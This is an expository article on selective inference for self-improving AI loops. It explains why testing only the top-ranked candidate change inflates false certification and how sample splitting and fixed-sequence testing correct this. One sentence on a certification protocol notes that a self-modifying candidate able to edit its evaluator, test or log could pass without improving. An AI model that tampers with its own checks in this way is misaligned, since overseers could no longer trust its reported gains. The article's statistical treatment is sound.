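# Selective inference when a model picks which candidate change to certify

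## What it means to certify a change

Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions about something the data helped to choose. The usual guarantees for a test or a confidence interval assume that the analyst chose what to test before looking at the data, "as though the right model were communicated to us by the angels", in the words of Shalizi's *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019). When the analyst uses the same data to choose and to test, the guarantees can fail. This issue now arises routinely in machine learning, because learned systems propose changes to models, programs and policies, and somebody has to decide which to adopt.

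A candidate change, or candidate, is a proposed modification that stays fixed once testing begins. The incumbent is the version now in use. The candidate's gain is its true expected score minus the incumbent's. This gain cannot be observed directly, and the measured gain is an estimate of it from a sample. A certificate is a statistical test, or a lower confidence bound, that must show a positive gain before the change is adopted. The certification sample is the data used to compute the certificate. A ranking model is a learned system whose scores decide which candidate goes forward.

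### Where a learned system does the choosing

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that many self-improving language-model systems share a core step. The system proposes a change to itself, tests it on a limited number of tasks, and adopts it if it scores higher than the current version. Prompt optimizers apply this step to instructions. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts and tends to build on those that lead on many individual tasks. A language model reads transcripts of a prompt in use and writes a revision. If the revision improves on a small batch of tasks, the optimizer tests it on the full validation set, and it returns the prompt with the best validation score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) compares GEPA with SkillOpt, which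 accepts an edit only if its score on a separate selection set is strictly higher than the best so far.

Coding agents can do the same to their own source code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-known example, uses benchmark scores to decide which earlier version to modify next. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make that decision without scoring candidates on downstream tasks. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, took an intermediate approach that uses a ranking model. They fitted a linear score to 96 edits of an agent's scaffold (its system prompt and the loop that runs and retries its code). At each later step, they used the score to rank eight new edits before running any of them, then evaluated only the top one. In cross-validation, the rank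 correlation between the fitted score and measured performance was weak, at 0.18 to 0.34. They used separate tasks for fitting the score, steering the search and making the final measurement.

In the third setting, online products, the sample consists of users and the test is a randomized experiment, or A/B test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a series of these experiments on candidate models and client configurations. Each experiment used a new independent sample of users, and the team did not adjust the p-values for the number of metrics or candidates. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language-model agent writes the recommendation strategies that the experiments test. At Meta, Lee, Samson and colleagues trained a ranking model on past A/B tests and used it to guide and select machine-written advertisements (*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization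 with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, 2026). In the main experiment, the ranking was useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for picking the winner. The advertisement it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, but its top 30 included five of the six advertisements that beat the best human-written one.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a candidate prompt and the incumbent both attempt the same n tasks, and each answer is right (1) or wrong (0). For task i, let dᵢ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. It is +1 where only the candidate succeeds, −1 where only the incumbent does, and 0 where they agree. The measured gain D is the average of the dᵢ. If s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ, the standard error of D, which is the typical distance between D and the true gain Δ, is

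SE = s / √n.

The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is

L = D − 1.645 × SE,

where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The rule is to adopt the candidate if L is above zero and otherwise to keep the incumbent.

Suppose that on 400 tasks the two versions agree on 336, only the candidate succeeds on 40, and only the incumbent succeeds on 24. The measured gain is 16/400, or 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is just under 0.4 and the standard error is 2 points, so the lower bound is about +0.7 points and the candidate is adopted. If the split had been 38 to 26, the measured gain would have been 3 points and the bound about −0.3, so the incumbent would have stayed even though the candidate scored higher. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same calculation with a two-sided interval of ±1.96 standard errors, which suits a report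 of the difference between two models. An adoption decision depends only on the lower side, so here the whole 5% error allowance is on that side.

### Error rates

The p-value is the probability of measuring a gain at least as large as the one observed if the true gain were exactly zero. It equals P(Z ≥ D/SE), where Z is a standard normal variable. For the 40–24 split, p is about 0.02. The bound L is above zero exactly when p is below 0.05, so the test and the bound always give the same decision.

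The normal curve is an approximation here, but right-or-wrong scores allow an exact test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify image classifiers. The test counts only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most one half, so the p-value for a 40–24 split is the chance of 40 or more heads in 64 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.030. When the result is close to the threshold, the choice of test can change the decision. A 39–25 split passes on the normal approximation (p = 0.04) and fails on the exact test (p = 0.052). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a pair of models on a public leaderboard for which one standard test gave 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. Naming the test beforehand prevents anyone from picking the one that gives the answer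 they want.

False certification means certifying a change whose true gain is zero or negative, the event that Δ ≤ 0 and L > 0. A test has level α if the probability of certifying is at most α whenever Δ ≤ 0. Power is the probability of certifying a change whose real gain has a given size:

power(Δ) = P(L > 0) = 1 − Φ(1.645 − Δ/SE),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Coverage belongs to the bound: a 95% lower bound lies at or below the true gain in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise, P(L ≤ Δ) ≥ 0.95. If Δ ≤ 0, a bound above zero must have missed Δ, and for that reason correct coverage implies control of false certification.

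With a standard error of 2 points the formula gives the following.

| True gain (points) | Probability of certification |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 91% |

The 5% error rate is a worst case that applies when a change does nothing. Clearly harmful changes are almost never certified. The test also fails to certify most changes worth 2 points, so a lack of certification is poor evidence that a change is useless.

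Solving the power formula for n gives the sample size needed to detect a gain of δ. Miller's version, adapted to a one-sided test with 80% power, is n = (1.645 + 0.842)² s²/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number of tasks needed. With s = 0.4, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 400 tasks and a 3-point gain about 1,100.

### The size of the standard error

Everything above depends on s, and scoring both versions on the same tasks helps keep it small. If two systems that each solve 80% of tasks ran on separate sets of 400, their variances would add, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and a candidate would need a measured gain of 4.7 points to pass. On shared tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and derived the rule of thumb that on many benchmarks the variance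 of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is a single model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that variance is 0.16, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. Hu and Tang, whose candidates were rewrites of one instruction, found per-task variances from about 0.03 to 0.2, or standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.45. A standard deviation of 0.4 is therefore realistic, though somewhat high for small edits.

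The remaining noise comes from the choice of tasks and from the randomness in language models' answers to them. Having each version answer every task several times reduces only the second source, which is typically the larger in Wang's measurements. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang puts the difference needed for significance at 11 points without pairing, 8 with it, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and repeated answers. The repeated answers must be averaged within each task, because treating them as extra independent tasks would make the standard error too small.

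Related tasks cause the same mistake. In MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, each problem appears in ten languages, and Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's score was 1.9 times the naive one. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, it was 3 times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for a paired difference, a nominal 5% test would certify a useless change 16 to 26% of the time, even without selection among candidates.

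The normal approximation also depends on sample size, and Wang regards it as adequate above about 100 tasks. For 15 to 100 tasks with right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends McNemar's mid-p test, a variant of the exact test above. Wu and colleagues also give a bound that is valid for any score between 0 and 1 at any sample size fixed in advance, D − √(2 ln(1/α)/n). This bound is very cautious, since with 400 tasks and α = 0.05 it requires a measured gain of 12.2 points, while the normal bound requires 3.3.

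### What exactly receives the certificate

Wu and colleagues distinguish certifying a checkpoint from certifying a training procedure, a difference that is easy to miss in an automated loop. Suppose the loop proposes a lower learning rate and trains a copy of the current model with it, and accuracy rises. The candidate could be the resulting checkpoint, with its weights frozen, or the procedure of using the lower learning rate from now on. For a checkpoint, each paired observation is the two models' scores on a newly sampled task, and the certificate concerns the expected score over such tasks. For a procedure, each paired observation is the outcome of a fresh run of each procedure, with new random seeds, and the certificate concerns the average over runs. If one trained model answers 400 tasks, that gives 400 observations about the checkpoint but only one about the procedure.

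Whether a claim is about a checkpoint or a recipe makes a large difference in practice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that retrained one recipe, changing only the random seed, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. If the same ratio held for the 4-point gain above, the standard error for a claim about the recipe would rise from 2 points to about 3.5. That would raise the threshold to 5.7 points, so the gain would be enough to certify the checkpoint but not the recipe.

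Like checkpoints, prompts and scaffolds can be tested on new tasks one by one once they are frozen, and the expected score includes the randomness of their answers. A claim that one optimizer finds better prompts than another is about procedures, so it should be tested over complete runs of each. Darzi and colleagues did this with twelve runs per search method. On one benchmark with GPT-4o, the agents found with their fitted score beat those found with a simpler ranking by 2.83 points on held-out tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 5.01. Against an established search method, the difference was 1.92 points, which would not earn a certificate because the interval, from −0.87 to 4.70, includes zero.

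A certificate is also specific to its tasks and its score. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger unseen population, so the conclusion extends beyond those tasks only if that assumption holds. Wu and colleagues drew images at random from a fixed pool, so they claim an improvement only on that pool, not on images in general. They also warn against clipping or otherwise transforming the scores before averaging, because the transformed differences can have a positive average when the raw ones do not.

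### The running example

All later calculations use the same numbers as before, but with 20 candidates. Each has 400 paired tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4 per task, so every measured gain has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A single test at the 5% level certifies a candidate whose measured gain exceeds 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 points. That threshold is right for one candidate fixed in advance and scored on fresh tasks. Choosing the best of the 20 by measured gain before testing it voids the test's 5% guarantee, as Hu and Tang note.

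Unless stated otherwise, the errors in the 20 measured gains are independent, as they would be if each candidate were compared with the incumbent on its own 400 tasks. Most real loops score all candidates on one set of tasks against one set of incumbent answers, so a lucky run by the incumbent lowers every measured gain at once. The noise estimates of Hu and Tang imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.56 between the errors of two rewrites of the same instruction. Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, but it counts the 20 candidates as 20 separate chances for a useless change to look good, which is somewhat more than they would have on shared tasks.

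## Why testing only the top-ranked candidate breaks the error bound

Each candidate k has a measured gain D(k), a true gain Δ(k) and a 95% lower bound L(k). For any one candidate fixed in advance, the bound guarantees that L(k) ≤ Δ(k) in at least 95% of repetitions.

A loop that tests only its best-measured candidate needs a different guarantee. Let w be the winner, the candidate with the highest measured gain. The guarantee must be that L(w) ≤ Δ(w) in 95% of repetitions, even though w may be candidate 7 in one repetition and candidate 12 in the next. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, call this problem inference on the winner. The 20 separate guarantees do not solve it, because a candidate with a large positive error is more likely to come first, so the winner's error tends to be higher than a typical candidate's.

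### Twenty candidates and no real gain

Suppose that all 20 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent. Each has a 5% chance of measuring above the 3.29-point threshold. They all have the same standard error, so the top-ranked candidate passes whenever any candidate passes. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of false certification.

Each individual guarantee still holds. Candidate 7 both ranks first and passes in only 3.2% of repetitions, which is below 5%. The same is true of each of the other 19 candidates. Only one candidate can rank first in each repetition, so these probabilities add, and the top-ranked candidate passes in 20 × 3.2% = 64% of repetitions.

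The average error also changes. For a single candidate, the error in units of the standard error follows the standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero. The largest of K independent errors is below v only if all K are, so its distribution function is Φ(v)ᴷ instead of Φ(v). The mean of this largest error, usually written κ, is 1.87 for K = 20. The winner's measured gain over the incumbent therefore averages 3.7 points, which is above the threshold, although its true gain is zero.

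| Candidates | False certification, independent errors | Winner's average measured gain (points) | False certification, correlation ½ | Winner's average measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.1 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 3.1 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 | 34% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 4.5 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 5.0 | 56% | 3.5 |

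The last two columns are closer to most real loops, where the candidates share their tasks and the incumbent's answers. At a correlation of one half, each error has a shared part and a candidate-specific part, with equal variances. The shared part moves all the measured gains together, so only the candidate-specific parts, with a standard deviation of 2 × √½ = 1.41 points, affect which one wins. Multiplying 1.41 by 1.87 gives 2.6 points. The shared part still affects the error rate, because a bad run by the incumbent can lift several useless candidates over the threshold at once.

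Collecting more tasks does not lower the error rate. With 40,000 tasks per candidate instead of 400, the standard error falls from 2 points to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.33 points, and the winner's average measured gain falls to 0.37 points. A useless winner still passes 64% of the time. The larger sample does reduce the overstatement and make a clearly harmful change less likely to pass.

The error rate is highest when every candidate has zero gain. If all 20 changes lowered the score by 2 points, each would pass 0.4% of the time and the top-ranked one would pass 8% of the time. Adding one good candidate only partly helps. If one change raises the score by 4 points and the other 19 have no effect, the naive rule certifies the good change 52% of the time, a useless one 34% of the time and nothing 14% of the time.

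### How much of the winner's lead is luck

In most loops some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Proposition 1 of Hu and Tang separates the genuine part from the rest. It assumes that the true gains of the K candidates come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that

D(k) = Δ(k) + c + η(k),

where c is the error that all candidates share and η(k) is candidate k's own error, with standard deviation e. All of these are independent of one another.

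The shared error drops out of the ranking, as before. What separates the candidates is Δ(k) + η(k), which has a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The best of K therefore measures κ√(s² + e²) above the group's average measured gain, on average. Part of that lead comes from a better true gain and part from a luckier error. When both are normal, the expected share of the lead that is real equals the share of the variance that is real:

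h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The rest is luck, and it would disappear in a new measurement. The expected overstatement of the winner's gain is

(1 − h²) × κ√(s² + e²) = κe² / √(s² + e²).

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. The formula leaves out the shared error c because it averages zero on fresh tasks. It may not average zero on tasks that a loop has used before, since the incumbent may be the incumbent because of good luck on those tasks.

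For 20 candidates with e = 2 points and an average true gain of zero, the formula gives the following.

| Spread of true gains, s (points) | Share of lead that is real | Measured gain of winner | True gain of winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 8.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Choosing the best-measured candidate is sensible in every row with a positive spread, because under this model that candidate has the highest expected true gain of the 20. The problem is using the same measurement again as evidence of how good the choice was.

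The overstatement depends on the spread of the true gains, not their average, but the average determines whether it does harm. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites of an instruction after the first made it worse. Suppose the average true gain μ is −2 points and the spread s is 1 point. On average, the winner then measures 2.2 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.2 points worse. Even a candidate with a measured gain of 3.29 points, just enough for a certificate, has an expected true gain of −0.9 points. Its measured gain would have to be 8 points for its expected true gain to reach zero.

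The normal model also gives every candidate the same standard error. In practice, an edit that changes many answers has a larger standard error than one that changes few, so if two edits are equally useless, the one that changes more answers is more likely to rank first in a long list.

### The optimizer's curse

Long before language models rewrote their own prompts, decision analysts had the same problem with projects ranked by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their result needs neither normal errors nor independent ones. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let b be the candidate that is truly best. Then

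D(w) − Δ(w) ≥ D(w) − Δ(b) ≥ D(b) − Δ(b).

The first step holds because no true gain exceeds Δ(b), and the second because no measured gain exceeds D(w). The sample does not affect which candidate is truly best, so b is fixed in advance and its error, on the right, averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, is never smaller than b's, so its average is at least zero.

The proof shows the direction of the bias but not its size, which depends on how far apart the candidates are. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with true values of −g, 0 and g and a standard error of 1. Because of a simulation error, their original article reported a bias of 0.22 standard errors for a gap of g = 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed this figure to 0.54. The bias therefore shrinks more slowly as g grows than the original article reported.

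| Gap between neighbors (standard errors) | Bias (standard errors) | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a standard error of 2 points and three candidates spaced 2 points apart, the winner's estimate would still have a bias of 1.1 points. The bias nearly vanishes only when the spacing reaches about 6 points, which is more than most edits to a working prompt are likely to bring. When one candidate is that far ahead, it wins in almost every repetition, so testing it is almost the same as testing a candidate fixed in advance. Zrnic and Fithian accordingly describe the problem as most serious when there are many close competitors. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, find the same pattern in randomized experiments, where the uncorrected estimate does best when the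 treatments differ widely.

Smith and Winkler also explain how correlation affects the bias, using an example that Ben-Haim's notes reproduce. Two alternatives are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an alternative with a high estimate. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time and the bias is gone. Negative correlation makes the bias worse.

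A company that runs A/B tests usually launches every feature that passes its own test, rather than only the top-ranked one. This selection also biases estimates of the launched features' total effect, a problem that *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses. In the running example, a useless change that passes the test has an average measured gain of 4.1 points, because only large errors pass. If a company tested 100 useless features, about five would pass, and their measured gains would add up to about 20 points of improvement that did not exist. Running more experiments does not average the bias away, because the errors that survive selection mostly have the same sign (*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, 2025).

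Loops often pick the candidate with the highest measured gain and certify it only if that gain passes a threshold. When the best of 20 useless candidates passes, its measured gain averages 4.3 points, hardly more than the 4.1 for a single useless candidate that passes. A reader who sees only the certified gain cannot tell from its size whether there was one candidate or 20, even though a useless candidate is certified more often when the loop picks the best of 20.

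A looser threshold lets in more harmful changes. Hu and Tang consider a loop that adopts any candidate with a positive measured gain. If a single candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard error, the loop adopts it 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain exceeds the true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2 points, the loop would log a 2-point loss as a gain of about 1 point, on average.

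### How the ranking depends on the certification sample

So far the ranking has used the measured gains themselves. A ranking model may use much less than that, or nothing at all. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that covers all of these arrangements. If the errors are normal, or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average bias of the chosen candidate is at most

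SE × √(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the measured gains. Mutual information is a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. Russo and Zou count only dependence on the noise, meaning whatever would change if someone collected the data again. A ranking model that is good at predicting true gains does not cause bias for that reason.

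If nothing in the ranking depends on the certification sample, I is zero and so is the bias. The 5% level then holds for the top-ranked candidate even if the ranking model is badly trained, and however much other data it used. A poor ranking only reduces power, because it selects poor candidates. Darzi and colleagues met this condition by using separate tasks.

The system that writes the candidates must also be independent of the certification sample. Many optimizers show a language model some tasks that the incumbent failed and ask for a better prompt. If those tasks come from the certification sample, the new prompt may fit them specifically. Hu and Tang warn that proposals can adapt to the selection set in this way, and in their main study they took the failure examples from a separate pool of 256 tasks. A rule that discards prompts above a certain length doesn't break the error bound,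 because a prompt's length doesn't depend on the errors on the sample.

Ranking candidates by their measured gains makes the choice depend on the sample as much as possible. With 20 equally good candidates, each is equally likely to win, so I equals ln 20 = 3.0 and the bound is 4.9 points. The actual bias is 3.7 points, and it gets closer to the bound as the number of candidates grows. Adding randomness to the choice lowers both. Picking at random among the top five would lower the bound to 3.3 points and the bias to 2.4, but the loop would often pass over the best candidate.

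A ranking model trained on the certification sample falls in between. If no candidate has a real gain, and the model's scores and the errors in the measured gains are jointly normal with correlation r, then the top-ranked candidate's average error is r times what it would be if the loop ranked by measured gain.

| Correlation r between scores and errors | Bias (points) | False certification |
|---|---|---|
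| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 41% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 64% |

The value of r depends on how closely the model can fit the data. For an ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, fitted to the measured gains of the same 20 candidates, r is about √(p/20), so five coefficients are enough to make it about 0.5. A flexible model that reproduces its training data exactly has r = 1, so ranking by its scores is the same as ranking by the measured gains. The table also shows that a certificate can be invalid even when the bias is small. At r = 0.2, the overstatement is less than a point, but useless changes pass twice as often as they should.

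Training the model on old candidates and using it to rank new ones reduces the dependence but does not remove it. Suppose the 400 tasks happen to include unusually many on which longer prompts do well. A model trained on earlier results from these tasks will learn to favor long prompts, and a new long prompt will score higher on them than it would on a typical sample of tasks. Having the language model answer the same tasks again does not help, because the inflated score comes from which tasks were chosen.

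Hiding the scores and letting the ranking model use only past pass-or-fail results does not by itself preserve the error bound. One such result carries at most ln 2 = 0.69 of mutual information, which limits the bias to 2.4 points in the running example. But the limit rises with each further result, and five results can carry more information than the full ranking of 20 equal candidates did. The content of the results matters even more than their number. If they include the current candidates' own results on the certification sample, the ranking model can put forward one that passed. That candidate will pass again, and the rate of false certification returns to 64%, the same as if the model had used the scores.

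Results for other candidates raise the error rate less. Suppose an earlier edit passed, so the ranking model proposes a similar edit whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the first edit's error. If neither edit has a real gain and both are tested against the same incumbent on the same tasks, the second passes 24% of the time, compared with 4% if the first had failed. A loop that follows up its successes on the same sample therefore exceeds its stated error rate even if every score stays hidden, so methods for safely reusing a sample have to limit how much information each result reveals.

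### The objection that there was only one test

A loop that ranks 20 candidates and tests only the first can need a correction for multiple testing, even though it computes only one p-value. This is easy to miss because such corrections are familiar from studies that report many p-values.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answered this objection for research in psychology. They distinguish a test chosen in advance from a single test that would have been different if the data had been different. Researchers who run the second kind often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. But a p-value is a probability over data sets that did not occur, so its meaning also depends on what the researchers would have done with those data sets. The loop tests candidate 7 on this sample but would have tested candidate 12 on another, so its error rate has to include both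 tests.

In psychology, this argument relies on guesses about what the researchers would have done, and Gelman and Loken acknowledge that criticizing a paper on that basis can seem unfair. An automated loop requires no such guesses because its selection rule is in the code. Anyone can run that code on simulated data with no real gains, and with 20 independent candidates, about 64 of every 100 runs will still end in a certificate. A loop that runs for months also actually repeats the procedure, with new candidates each time.

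A better version of the objection comes from Bayesian statistics. If the loop's operator knows the distribution of true gains and the errors are independent, the best estimate of candidate 7's gain depends only on candidate 7's own measurement. In Hu and Tang's model, that estimate is μ + h²(D − μ), which does not include the number of candidates. With μ = 0 and s = 2, a candidate that measures 5.3 points has an expected true gain of 2.6, whether it was the only candidate or the best of 20. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of correction, which pulls every estimate toward a prior expectation before anyone chooses. *Overcoming the winner's curse* shows that intervals built this way have the right coverage for the total effect of features launched after A/B tests when the company's prior beliefs are correct.

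That condition is hard to check, and Ben-Haim asks where the prior distributions are supposed to come from. If the operator assumed a spread of 4 points when the real spread was 1, the correction would reduce the measured 5.3 points to 4.2 instead of the correct 1.1.

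## Choosing on one sample and certifying on another

Sample splitting corrects for selection without assumptions about how true gains are distributed. The loop ranks the candidates on one sample and computes the certificate on another, so the top-ranked candidate has the same guarantee as a candidate fixed in advance.

The proof is short. Let H stand for everything that happened before the certification sample existed: the proposals, the ranking model's training, its scores and the resulting choice w. Given H, w is one particular candidate with one particular true gain. If the certification sample is independent of H, knowing H does not change the sample's distribution, so the ordinary bound applies:

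P(L(w) ≤ Δ(w) | H) ≥ 0.95.

This holds for every possible H, so it also holds on average over H, which gives P(L(w) ≤ Δ(w)) ≥ 0.95.

The proof places no conditions on the ranking model. In *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) prove a similar result for when several models are selected and the user wants bounds on the whole distribution of a measure such as response time. They prove that splitting the data keeps the expected share of selected models with wrong bounds below the chosen level for any selection rule.

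In the running example with 20 useless candidates, certifying the winner on 400 fresh tasks lowers the rate of false certification from 64% to 5%. However, splitting a fixed stock of tasks between choosing and certifying reduces statistical power.

### Rank, freeze, draw, test once

Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a protocol for systems that modify themselves. The system proposes candidates, screens them on development data and chooses one. It then freezes that candidate, along with the incumbent, the score, the rule for sampling tasks and the test. It records the attempt and the error level assigned to it before collecting the paired scores and running the test. It adopts the candidate if the candidate passes and the version to be deployed is the one it tested. The log keeps every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones. Candidates must have no way to change the evaluator, the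 test or the log, since a candidate that could edit them might pass without improving on the incumbent.

Several common practices break the independence that the proof requires, or turn one test into several.

Duplicate tasks are the easiest to overlook. Suppose both samples have 400 tasks and share 80 of them. If the models give the same answers each time, a candidate's errors on the two samples have a correlation of 0.2, enough to double the certification's error rate to about 10%. Reworded copies of a task and certification tasks used to train the candidate can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues show that repeated tasks do no harm in one case, when the claim concerns only a fixed pool and the system draws at random from the whole pool after freezing the candidate. A candidate that has memorized part of the pool does perform better on that pool.

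A second try after a failure also raises the error rate. If the loop tests a useless candidate at the 5% level and, after a failure, tests it or another useless one on a new sample at the same level, the chance that at least one test passes is 9.75%. With ten tries it is 40%. Adding data to the failed test raises the error rate too, though less obviously. If the loop tests a useless candidate on 400 tasks and, after a failure, adds 400 more and tests all 800, with both tests at the 5% level, the candidate passes one of them 8% of the time. The same inflation occurs when a program restarts after a failure and keeps no record of the earlier attempt. Repeated attempts are valid only if they share an error budget.

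Retuning is a problem whether the candidate fails or passes. If a developer reads the failed tasks and edits the prompt, the edited prompt is a new candidate that depends on the certification sample, so that sample has become development data. If the prompt passes and someone then makes a small improvement, the certificate applies only to the old wording.

### Using more of the ranking than its top entry

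Fixed-sequence testing goes down the ranking, tests each candidate at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Every candidate that passed receives a certificate. The probability that any of these certificates is false is still at most 5%.

The stopping rule keeps the chance of any false certification at or below 5%, although several tests at 5% each would normally exceed that in total. Let u be the highest-ranked candidate whose true gain is zero or negative. The ranking does not depend on the certification sample, so neither does u. Every candidate ranked above u has a real gain, so certifying one is not an error. The procedure reaches candidates below u only if u passes, so a false certification requires u to pass, which has a probability of at most 5%. If there is no such u, no certificate can be false. The candidates may share a certification sample, because the proof does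 not depend on how their errors are related.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn then Test* that the user may adopt any certified candidate for any reason, including its measured gain on the certification sample. The error bound still holds after this choice because it covers all the certificates together. However, the measured gain of a candidate chosen for that gain is subject to the winner's curse, so the certificate supports the claim that the gain is positive but not the estimate of its size.

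Under fixed-sequence testing, the chance of certifying at least one candidate is the chance that the top-ranked one passes, the same as if it were tested alone. The ranking should therefore order candidates by their chance of passing rather than by how large their gains may be. Suppose a small edit has a true gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1 point, and a larger edit has a true gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2.5. The small edit passes 99% of the time and the larger one 77%. Testing the small edit first certifies something 99% of the time and, if the errors are independent, still certifies the larger edit about 77% of the time. Testing the larger edit first certifies nothing 23% of the time.

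Weighted Bonferroni can still certify another candidate if the top pick fails. Each candidate k has its own error level α(k), chosen before the certification sample is examined, and the levels add up to at most 5%. A useless candidate k passes with probability at most α(k), so the probability that any useless candidate passes is at most 5%. Candidates that seem more likely to work get higher levels, whereas plain Bonferroni gives every candidate the same level.

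The table below compares the methods for a shortlist of three candidates. One has a true gain of 5 points and the other two have none. Each candidate has its own 400 tasks. The weighted version gives the top candidate 3% and the others 1% each.

| Rank of the good candidate | Certified if only the top is tested | Certified by fixed-sequence testing | Certified by weighted Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
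| 1 | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 57% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |

If the good candidate is equally likely to be second or third when it is not first, fixed-sequence testing does better only when the ranking puts it first at least 88% of the time. Few ranking models are likely to be that accurate. Weighted shares are better for a model that is useful only for making a shortlist, like the one at Meta, although testing three candidates takes more resources than testing one.

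Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to combine the two methods, called sequential graphical testing, which comes from medical statistics. Each candidate starts with a share of the error level, and when one passes, its share goes to other candidates according to rules set in advance. In the example above, if the top candidate passes at 3%, the next could be tested at 4% instead of 1%. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the top candidate starts with the full 5% and all of it moves to the next candidate after each pass.

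### Model settings and policies

*Learn then Test* applies these methods to the settings of a trained model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports a label. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds a limit chosen by the user. The method computes a p-value for each setting from a calibration set, which serves as the certification sample. It then uses a procedure such as fixed-sequence testing to decide which settings pass.

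The order can come from the problem, without a ranking model. A strict confidence threshold yields few labels and usually few mistakes, so testing starts there and moves to looser thresholds until one fails. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same approach to recommendations, starting with small sets of items and enlarging them until a test fails. The advantage over plain Bonferroni varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large improvements in power, but in one image-labeling comparison the median number of labels rose only from 5 with Bonferroni to 6 with ordered testing, and the 90th percentile was 13 with either method.

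When several settings interact, there may be no natural order in which to test their combinations. One object detector in *Learn then Test* has three settings with 6,250 combinations, and every setting affects all three error rates that the user wants to limit. For such cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose using one part of the calibration data to identify a promising sequence of combinations and the other part to test them in that order.

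*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach and applies it to a Transformer text classifier that can save computation by dropping input tokens, skipping parts of each layer or stopping at an early layer. An optimizer searches one part of the data for the Pareto frontier, the combinations of these settings that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. The method uses p-values from the same data to rank these combinations, starting with those that seem most likely to pass. It then runs fixed-sequence tests on the other part of the data and returns nothing if no combination passes. Because the tests use separate data, the search can cover very many combinations without weakening the guarantee.

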